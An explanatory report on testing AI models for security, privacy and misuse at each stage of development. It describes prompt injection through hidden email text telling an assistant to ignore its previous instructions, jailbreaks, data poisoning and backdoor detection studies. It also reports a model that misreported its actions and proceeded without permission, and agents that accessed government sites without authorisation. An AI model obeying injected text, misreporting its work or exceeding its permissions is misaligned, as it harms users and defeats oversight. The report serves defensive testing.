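# Testing AI models for security, privacy and misuse throughout development

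## What is tested, and what are the stages of building a model?

An AI model is a program that has learned from examples how to produce text, images or actions. The organisations that build models, and the firms that turn them into products, test them by red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses before others do. They look for ways to break or hijack the system, for leaks of personal data, and for help the model might give to someone who wants to do harm. Much of this work now concerns general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which one company trains and many others build on.

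Testers attack AI systems because nobody can yet prove them safe. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts machine learning with modern cryptography, which often uses algorithms that can be proved secure under certain conditions. No such proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use. Engineers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new kind of attack may show that they don't.

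### The stages of a model's life

Published accounts differ on where a model's lifecycle begins and ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, lists six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. The European security standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also covers design at the start and disposal at the end, so the two documents together cover eight stages.

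During design, a team decides what the system is for and which data and tools it may access. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends involving critics from the start to ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do.

In the next stage, data collection, developers and hired data workers gather enormous numbers of examples, largely from the internet, then remove duplicates and some of the harmful material. In pretraining, the developer feeds these examples to a neural network, and a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections, called weights, whenever the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad abilities, including some the developer does not want.

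Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of data. This data can be example answers to imitate, human judgements of which outputs are better, or problems whose solutions a computer can check. At this stage, developers usually teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Refusals are one kind of safeguard, which is any measure that keeps a model from helping with harm. Other safeguards include filters and account checks.

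Engineers then build an application around the model. They write standing instructions for it (the system prompt) and connect it to other software and data, such as a chat window, web search or a company's files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, content processing and web access. An agent is an application that lets the model carry out tasks through other software.

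A developer can release a model by keeping it on computers it controls and answering customers' requests over the internet, or by publishing the model's weights. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so the choice largely determines what an attacker can do later. During operation, the firms in charge monitor how people use the system, fix faults and update it. Retirement means withdrawing the system and securely deleting its data and settings. A developer cannot retire an open-weight model this way because it cannot delete the copies others have downloaded.

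In practice, the stages do not always happen in order. Developers go back and forth between fine-tuning and testing, and an update during operation may involve new data and more training. Different parties also control the model at different stages.

| Stage | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|
| Design | The developer for the model; each later firm for its own product |
| Data collection | The developer, along with whoever owns or manages the data |
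| Pretraining | The developer, sometimes on rented computers |
| Fine-tuning | The developer first, then any firm that adapts the model |
| Building the application | The adapting or deploying firm, or the developer for its own products |
| Release | The developer for the model; the deploying firm for the application |
| Operation | The deploying firm, and the developer too if it hosts the model |
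| Retirement | Every firm that holds a copy of the model or its data |

ETSI divides the roles slightly differently. Its "developers" include firms that create or adapt a model, and its "system operators" are the firms that deploy and maintain a system. It gives separate duties to "data custodians", who control permission to use the data and are responsible for its integrity. One company can hold all of these roles. When different companies hold them, a weakness in the original model can pass into every product built on it, and a firm that later builds on the model can add other weaknesses, for instance by connecting it to confidential files. The deploying firm is responsible to its customers for the result, though it may have had no influence over the first four stages.

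### Three kinds of failure

An employer might take a model from a developer, fine-tune it on years of company correspondence, and connect it to staff mailboxes. The resulting assistant reads and summarises each worker's email, and can write and send replies. It can fail in three ways, which differ in who attacks and who is harmed.

In a security failure, an outsider turns the system against its owner or user. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's testing, gives an example involving an assistant that summarizes a worker's email. A scammer sends the worker an email containing hidden text, which tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and display a malicious link. The worker asks for a summary and clicks the link, which leads to malware or data theft. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection,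 a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, against its user's interest. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell its user's commands from commands inside a message.

A privacy failure happens when the model reveals data about people. Suppose a colleague asks the assistant a few questions about staffing and it reproduces details of somebody's medical leave from the old correspondence. The person harmed may never have used the assistant. The colleague doesn't have to be deliberately attacking the system, since a curious question may be enough. The data might come from the model's training, as it does here, or from documents that the application looks up while it runs.

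In misuse, the user is the attacker and third parties are harmed. The worker asks the assistant for a thousand convincing letters from a bank, each tailored to a different stranger, and the assistant writes them. The product is doing what its user wants, without anyone having hijacked it. Microsoft's team tested a more ambitious scam of this type. They used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, to get a language model to accept a scammer's objective, then connected it to speech software so it could talk with a victim.

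The categories can overlap. If the scammer's hidden text had told the assistant to forward a customer list, a security failure would have caused a loss of privacy. The distinction between security and misuse matters more for anyone choosing a defence, because the assistant should keep following its user's instructions when it encounters a prompt injection but refuse them when the user is attempting misuse. Making a model better at following instructions can therefore help with the first problem and worsen the second. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3 family of models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which the researchers warned may also make a model easier to jailbreak.

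### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST published the catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025 as AI 100-2. It gives testers a common vocabulary and sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The team came from NIST, two government AI institutes, Cisco and Northeastern University.

For models that generate content, the two main stages are training and use. During training, an attacker can plant material in the data so that the model later misbehaves (data poisoning). This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Once the model is in use, attacks come through its inputs.

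The taxonomy lists four goals. An attacker may want to stop other people from using the system (availability), make it produce what the attacker wants (integrity), extract restricted information (privacy), or get around the owner's limits on its use (misuse). There are also four kinds of access. The scammer in the email example controls a resource, in this case a message that the model will read. Other attackers control part of the training data, can only send queries, or can change the model itself, as anyone can with an open-weight model. An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from complete ("white-box" attacks) to little or none ("black-box" attacks).

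These goals don't exactly match the three kinds of failure. Availability and integrity both belong to security. NIST defines privacy more broadly than leaks about people, since it includes theft of the model's weights or design, which harms the model's owner. It defines misuse more narrowly, since someone must circumvent a technical restriction. If a model helps a scammer because nobody ever restricted it, NIST's definition doesn't count that as an attack, even though the scammer's victims are harmed just as much.

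Attackers can use the same technique for different goals, so NIST's taxonomy lists prompt injection through outside content under availability, integrity and privacy. The taxonomy deliberately leaves conventional hacking to other catalogues, which means it is not a complete checklist. In one video-processing product, for example, Microsoft's team found an outdated software component that an attacker could have used to reach internal systems without exploiting any weakness in the AI model. NIST plans to update the taxonomy every year.

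### What different tests can show

Before attacking anything, testers need a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what access, by what route and to what end. It determines which attacks the testers may try and what counts as a success. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the idea with a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. The bank gives them lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears someone who might talk an employee into opening the door. A team with the wrong equipment may fail to get in and leave the bank with a false sense of security. For the email assistant, one threat model is that an outsider with some knowledge of the system, who can only send messages, hides instructions in one of them so that the assistant sends company data to the outsider.

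Red teaming is good at finding failures that nobody had listed in advance, because the testers change their approach as they learn. Finding a failure proves that it can happen, but is much weaker evidence of how common it is. If the testers find nothing, that shows only that they did not succeed with the access and time they had. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, notes that results are also hard to compare, since each exercise uses attacks suited to its own target.

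A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, run the same way on every model. An early example from MLCommons, an industry and research group, tested each model with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm and scored the answers automatically. This makes models comparable, but only on harms that someone has already thought to include. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks and red teaming inform each other. For example, a harm that a red team discovers one year can become a benchmark item the next.

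Penetration tests come from ordinary computer security. Testers try to break into a defined set of computers, networks or applications, and can show that a particular technical flaw lets an intruder in. In the email example, they would attack the login page and the mail server, and might never query the model. Majumdar and colleagues treat red teaming as broader because it also covers people, procedures and the assumptions behind a design.

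An audit compares records and practices with a stated standard. An auditor can establish that a firm ran the tests it promised, kept the results and fixed the problems it found. A clean audit does not show that the system would survive an attack, unless the auditor also commissions a test attack. Audits depend on written records, which can come from the audit trail that ETSI requires developers to keep for their models, datasets and prompts.

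Both red teams and benchmarks commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal under stated conditions. If testers send the assistant 200 emails with hidden instructions and it follows the instructions in six, the rate is 6/200, or 3 per cent. The number of attempts allowed is an important condition, because a real scammer can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent 3 per cent chance, the probability that at least one of 100 emails would succeed is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Models can also respond differently to identical input, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work, and testers often repeat the same attack many times.

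### Where AI red teaming came from

Majumdar and colleagues trace the name "red team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. American military simulations during the Cold War kept the colours, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began to use red teams against classified computer systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" of specialists to do similar work.

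Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. At first the team looked mainly for traditional software flaws and for inputs that fool older kinds of model, such as image classifiers. Its work grew as language models entered the company's products, and by October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

Red teaming reached the wider public in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence invited anyone to attack models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Business Wire's announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, put the number of participants at 2,244. The White House had backed the event, and its article *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) declared that the event had shown red teaming could work for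 AI on a large scale, although analysis of the results was still under way. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, participants found it rather hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but very easy to make them state falsehoods.

The next year's event was less ambitious and closer to professional practice. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), everyone examined a single model with the same open-source software, and the event emphasized how to report a flaw properly. Both events started with models that had already been built. Majumdar and colleagues object to this habit across the industry because a red team's original job was to question a plan before anyone carried it out.

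## Why test at several stages and not only before release?

A team that tests only the finished model can find many of its faults, but it may be too late to fix some of them. For example, data planted by an attacker is easiest to delete before training starts. Other faults can appear only later, since an assistant cannot follow instructions in a scammer's email until somebody connects it to a mailbox. The main tests therefore change from stage to stage.

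| Stage | Security | Privacy | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Work out who might attack and through which inputs | Ask whether the system needs personal data at all | List what the system must never help with |
| Data collection | Trace sources and search for planted material | Search for personal details and repeated records | Search for dangerous material to filter out |
| Pretraining | Look for backdoors in saved versions of the model | Check whether the model repeats made-up records placed in the data (canaries) | Measure dangerous abilities as they develop |
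| Fine-tuning | Test whether the model obeys instructions inside documents | Try to work out whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference) | Try to get past the model's refusals |
| Building the application | Hide instructions in everything the application reads | Try to reach another user's records | Attempt harmful tasks with the connected tools |
| Release | Attack the complete system | Repeat the leak tests on the final version | Attack all the safeguards together; for open weights, remove the refusals first |
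| Operation | Repeat attacks after each change | Check logs and newly added documents for leaks | Look for abusive accounts and try new jailbreaks |
| Retirement | Check that old passwords and connections no longer work | Check that no data remains in backups | Check who still has a working copy |

Only a company that builds, releases and runs its own model could carry out all 24.

### Faults tied to one stage

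If someone plants a few hundred poisoned web pages in a training set, the developer can delete them before pretraining, provided it recognises them. After pretraining, their influence is spread through the model's weights, and deleting the pages doesn't change the model. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) warn that removing a backdoor may be intractable in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a guide from the University of California, Berkeley.

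Checking the data early can still miss problems, because a poisoned page can look ordinary and nobody can observe a backdoor until there is a model to run. The developer may discover the fault only after training and then have to go back to the data to fix it. The developer can do this only if it kept the data and recorded where each part came from.

Memorised records are hard to remove for a similar reason, because the weights contain no separate entry for each person that an engineer could delete. The developer can repeat pretraining without the record, but this is slow and expensive. Filtering the model's answers is another option, but it leaves the record in the weights. The developer can also try unlearning, which adjusts the weights to weaken selected knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists targeted unlearning and data filtering among the ways to keep harmful knowledge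 out of a model. If the model is open-weight, none of these remedies changes the copies people have already downloaded.

Testers can learn only a little about prompt injection early in development. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that helps a company's security staff sort alerts. An intruder with no password and no access to the assistant leaves text on a web page telling automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms. If the assistant reads the page and obeys, analysts may never learn of a serious break-in.

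Testers could try similar text on the model on its own to see how readily it follows embedded instructions. But the damage depends on which pages the assistant retrieves, which tools it can use and whether a person must approve its decisions. Engineers settle those details when they build the application, and most of the remedies also apply to the application. Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest labelling outside content as untrusted, limiting the assistant's tools, and requiring a person to confirm any decision to downgrade an alert.

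### A seven-stage plan

Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. During design, for instance, the red team asks how users might come to rely too much on the system, and whether engineers have built in a way to monitor it. At the data stage, the team asks whether someone could identify people in supposedly anonymous records, or combine harmless datasets into a revealing one.

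During development, the red team looks for compromised software libraries and for ways to tamper with the code or the model. At deployment, it checks what happens if an update fails and engineers have to restore the previous version. During maintenance, staff can learn to ignore real alarms if the monitoring system raises too many false ones. A red team is also needed at retirement, because backups can still hold personal data and other systems may depend on the one the firm is switching off.

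The scheme helps identify what a testing plan leaves out, but it is a conceptual proposal and includes no experiment comparing it with testing at the end. It also groups pretraining and fine-tuning under "development", which hides an important boundary for a firm that adapts an open-weight model, because the firm controls only the fine-tuning.

### Gates and triggers for retesting

A gate is a point in development that a model may pass only if it meets stated test conditions. Release is the obvious place for a gate. Barrett and colleagues recommend updating the main risk checks whenever a developer decides whether to proceed with a major stage or investment, which would include starting a large training run. They also suggest scaling up in increments, which lets a developer test a smaller model before paying for a larger one. A gate is easy to bypass if nobody set the threshold before seeing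 the results, or if the person in charge has no authority to stop the project.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues point out that penetration test results can become outdated after a model update, a change in the documents the system retrieves, or a new workflow. They want firms to check changes to prompts, tool permissions and model versions against known failures before the changes go live. A retest need not repeat everything, because different changes put different results in doubt.

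| Trigger | Why old results may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) | More training may weaken refusals or add memorised data | Attacks, leak tests and refusals |
| More compute | A larger training run may produce new abilities | Dangerous abilities, then the safeguards against them |
| A new tool | A hijacked model can do more damage | Prompt injection and permissions |
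| A new use | Different people may attack, for different reasons | The threat model, then whichever tests it calls for |

A retest also needs enough attempts to detect a change. Suppose an email assistant followed hidden instructions in 6 of 200 test emails before an update and 12 of 200 afterwards. The measured attack success rate doubled, but if the true rate was 4.5 per cent both times, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in nearly one comparison in five. The firm should run more attempts before it either blames the update or calls it safe.

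### When the large developers test

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties the timing of safeguards to two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI therefore has to measure a model's abilities before training ends to know whether it has crossed the Critical threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them under the oversight of a board committee.

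In 2026, OpenAI applied the Critical threshold for the first time. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI ran more evaluations, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* concluded that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

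A highly capable model can do damage before release, even during a test. In July 2026 OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI now monitors every internal use that involves tools. This monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

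By November, OpenAI had organised its safeguards around three phases, which it set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. When its own staff begin to use a model, it tests alignment, meaning how well the model does what people want, and closely monitors the model's behaviour. When it releases the model to customers, it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

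OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also argues for a check during training, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. (Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts.) OpenAI aspires to make this documentation as thorough as the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power.

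Commitments are looser after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states only that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a firmer commitment under EU rules. At least every six months, OpenAI reconsiders whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, and it must revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration raises the risk. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release its successor in October, so six months is a long time between reviews, and the requirement to revise reports after specific changes matters more.

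Other developers have used increases in compute to decide when to test again. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to evaluate models again after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Both companies have since revised these policies.

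### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

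Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model's release or cancelled it. Beaumont (2026) described a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, whereas Ray (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release the model. Zeff reported that the company would work on the safety of future models instead. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

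The gate stopped a model that OpenAI had intended to launch within weeks. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the gate was, because OpenAI was judging its own product and Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" includes no score or threshold. The case is better evidence for retesting each version. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but less honest, so the earlier model's results would have been a poor guide to its behaviour.

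These faults also fall partly outside the three kinds of failure, because a model can mislead its user or exceed its permissions without any attacker. A test plan designed only for attackers could miss them.

### Are faults cheaper to fix early?

Advocates of early testing often say it also saves money. Security engineers call the practice "shifting left", because the early stages are on the left of a project timeline. IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* lists it as a benefit of organising AI safeguards by stage. The idea comes from software engineering, where many people believe that mistakes get much more expensive to fix the longer they remain.

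*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence of this effect. The paper counted a late fix as very much harder only if it took more effort than the fixes in all earlier phases combined. Under this demanding standard, a three-hour fix in the third phase would not qualify if fixes took one hour in the first phase and two in the second. But the definition alone doesn't explain the result, because in the overwhelming majority of comparisons the time needed did not rise significantly.

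They also found the older evidence thin. Nearly every citation led back to a 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*, or related works, which used data from large systems of the 1970s. Participants from Toshiba and IBM had reported that a fix after delivery could cost more than 100 times as much as an early one, but the raw data was unavailable. At one NASA centre, fixing certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours early in a project and 1.5 hours late in a project.

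The study has an important weakness. All 171 projects used the same development method, and two of the researchers worked for the organization that had created and promoted it. The researchers argue that the method mainly improves record-keeping and could not have removed such a large effect, but the projects may still have been unusually well run.

No comparable study of AI models seems to exist, and the software result may not carry over. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code late in a project, but a developer may have to retrain a model to remove the effects of poisoned data. Other AI faults are easy to fix at any time. For example, if an assistant can send money without approval, an engineer can withdraw that permission in minutes. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI lost a release because it found the problem late, but nobody knows whether an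 earlier test would have caught it. The stronger argument for early testing is that some remedies are no longer available later, whatever the average cost of a fix.

### An example: a model trained on support tickets

Imagine a broadband company that wants an assistant to answer customers' questions. It has 300,000 old support tickets and plans to fine-tune an open-weight model on them.

During design, the company notices that anyone who can send a ticket can send the assistant instructions. Its threat model therefore describes a customer, or someone posing as one, who wants another customer's details. The company decides that the assistant can learn to solve faults without knowing names, addresses or card numbers.

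The tickets are the only part of the training data that the company can inspect. It removes personal details and duplicates, looks for suspicious text that someone may have planted, and then checks 1,000 random tickets by hand. Even if the checkers find no personal details, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or 900 tickets in the full set. The company also adds made-up customers as canaries.

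An organization that downloads a published model has to take its pretraining largely on trust. It can confirm that its copy matches the developer's file, but this doesn't show that the model is safe. It can also read the developer's test results and run its own attacks, but it probably can't examine the original training data. Ordinary test questions can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't know, however many it runs.

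The company runs the same tests before and after fine-tuning to separate faults it introduced from those it inherited. If the new version gives harmful advice that the original refused to give, the company's own training is the likely cause. If the model recites a canary's account number, it may have memorised real customers' details too. The company still has the tickets and the original model, so it can clean the data further and train again.

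Next, engineers connect the assistant to incoming tickets and the customer database. Testers log in as one customer and try to obtain another's address, both by asking and by hiding instructions in a ticket. The best remedy is to make the database itself return only the logged-in customer's records, so that a hijacked assistant can't retrieve anyone else's. The model could still reveal anything it memorised, which is why the canary test matters.

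The company sets the conditions for release in advance. The assistant must not disclose another customer's data in any of 500 attempts, and it must not repeat a canary. The head of security, who has no launch deadline to meet, makes the final decision. The company releases the assistant to a small group of customers first. If it rents computers to run the assistant, it must trust their owner to protect the model and the conversations.

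Three months later, a manager wants the assistant to issue refunds of up to £50. This adds a new tool and gives people a new reason to attack, so the company revises its threat model and repeats the prompt injection tests. It doesn't need to search the old tickets again. If it later fine-tunes the model on recent tickets, it must check those for personal details and repeat the leak tests.

When the company retires the assistant, it deletes the tickets, conversation logs and backups. It also has to delete the fine-tuned weights, because they may contain customer data that its tests never found.

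## How are models tested for security weaknesses?

Security testers who attack a finished application can usually see whether the attack worked. But when they search training data or a trained model for something an attacker planted, they often don't know what they are looking for, so they can conclude much less from finding nothing.

### Searching the training data

Testers start by checking the data's provenance, meaning where each part came from and who has handled it since. The developer stores a fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from its contents, and computes it again before training. If someone has altered the file in between, the codes differ. Neither the provenance records nor the fingerprints reveal tampering that happened before the developer collected the data, such as an attacker's edits to a web page that the developer later copied.

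The developer therefore also searches the text itself. Software can flag strange character strings, passages that recur suspiciously often, and nonsensical text, but fluent, varied documents are much harder to detect.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. This would protect large models, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to control more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

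The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Larger models received more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran each combination three times. The documents trained the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. To check whether the backdoor worked, they compared the model's text with and without the trigger.

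The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

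For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. If ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one in 620,000 would be poisoned. Someone reading documents at random would need to read almost 1.9 million to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Planting 250 is easier. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text.

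The study doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough against today's leading models. Applying the figure to many current models is an extrapolation, because they have far more than 13 billion parameters. The researchers also leave open whether it would take more poisoned documents to teach something more complex than gibberish, such as making an agent act maliciously only in certain situations. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. Although the result is a poor estimate of what a serious attack would require, it is a good reason to stop relying on the volume of clean data for protection.

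### Searching a trained model for backdoors

Ordinary tests rarely expose a backdoor, because they are unlikely to include the trigger that activates it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger without being given in advance what it is or does.

The scanner relies on three traits of backdoored models. These models tend to reproduce fragments of the data that poisoned them when given only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation. When the trigger appears, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the hidden behaviour. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects.

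*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a scan that caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which would be a nuisance for a firm that scans hundreds of models.

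The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can only access a model over the internet can't use it. Microsoft also reports that the scanner has more difficulty with triggers that lead to varied output, such as insecure code. Triggers that consist of a topic rather than a phrase may be harder still. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checks the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 samples drawn freely from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it.

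Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, to compare detection methods in *ToxScreen*. They assumed an auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three methods that gradually refine a prompt found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A cruder search inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and looked for the token that changed the model's behaviour most. This search found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked.

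A real auditor would find this search much harder, because the researchers had put the true trigger on the list of candidates and tried each candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared during training. Even with these advantages, the search takes about 3.6 million prompts per model. Covering every two-token phrase from the same list would mean testing 576 million candidates, although an auditor could skip many if half the phrase is enough to activate the backdoor. Some backdoors have no trigger word, such as one type Hughes and colleagues built, in which the model disparages a famous person whenever that person comes up. They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but that unusual vulnerability to jailbreaks is a useful warning sign.

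A newer approach examines a model's weights without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The method was less reliable on eight models trained to evade detection, where the trigger no longer ranked first overall but still ranked first in some individual part of the weights.

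A firm can confirm a suspected backdoor trigger by typing it into the model. Finding no trigger doesn't rule out a backdoor, so the firm should still limit what the model could do if it misbehaved.

### Model files and software dependencies

An attacker can hide ordinary malware in the files that make up a downloaded model. Microsoft warns that loading such a file can run the attacker's code before anyone types a prompt. This is possible because some file formats can store program instructions alongside the weights. Safer formats hold only the weights and a description of how to arrange them.

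A file scanner inspects the contents of a model file without running them. It looks for known malware and for instructions that a model has no reason to contain, such as a command to start another program. It can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor consists of numbers like the other weights, so a firm also needs to scan the weights for backdoors.

Signing protects a file on its way from the publisher to the user. The publisher computes the file's fingerprint and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Testers can check this protection by altering a copy of the model and seeing whether the system refuses to load it. Signing doesn't detect poisoned training data, because a developer who didn't know about the poisoning would still sign the model.

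Models also depend on many other software packages. Testers list each package with its version and compare the list with public databases of known flaws. They need to repeat this check while the model is in use, because people keep discovering new flaws. The check can catch faults like the outdated component that Microsoft's red team found in a video-processing product, without testers having to attack the AI model.

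### How a prompt injection test works

To test an application for prompt injection, testers give it a legitimate task, place an attack in outside content it will read during the task, and check what it does. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of such tests. It simulates an office workspace, a team chat service, a travel agency and a bank, all with invented data.

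In one workspace test, the user asks an agent how many appointments they have today. An attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent retrieves, telling it to email the attacker a security code from the user's account. When the agent has finished, an ordinary program inspects the simulated mailbox to see whether the security code went to the attacker. A separate check determines whether the user got the right answer. The designers did not use a language model as the judge because instructions that hijacked the agent might hijack the judge too.

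The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gave 629 tests. The workspace, for example, had 40 tasks and six goals, which made 240 tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current total at more than 900.

AgentDojo reports three scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
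| Benign utility | The share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks |
| Utility under attack | The share of tests in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects, despite the attack |
| Attack success rate | The share of tests in which the attacker's goal is met |

The attack success rate can be misleading without the other two measures. An agent that refused to open any email would have a rate of zero but be useless as an email assistant. A weak model can also look secure because it lacks the skill to carry out the attacker's instructions. In their original tests, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

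The imaginary broadband company could score its ticket tests the same way, checking whether the customer got a correct answer about a faulty router and whether another customer's address appeared anywhere in the output.

Tests like these can also be used to compare models. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

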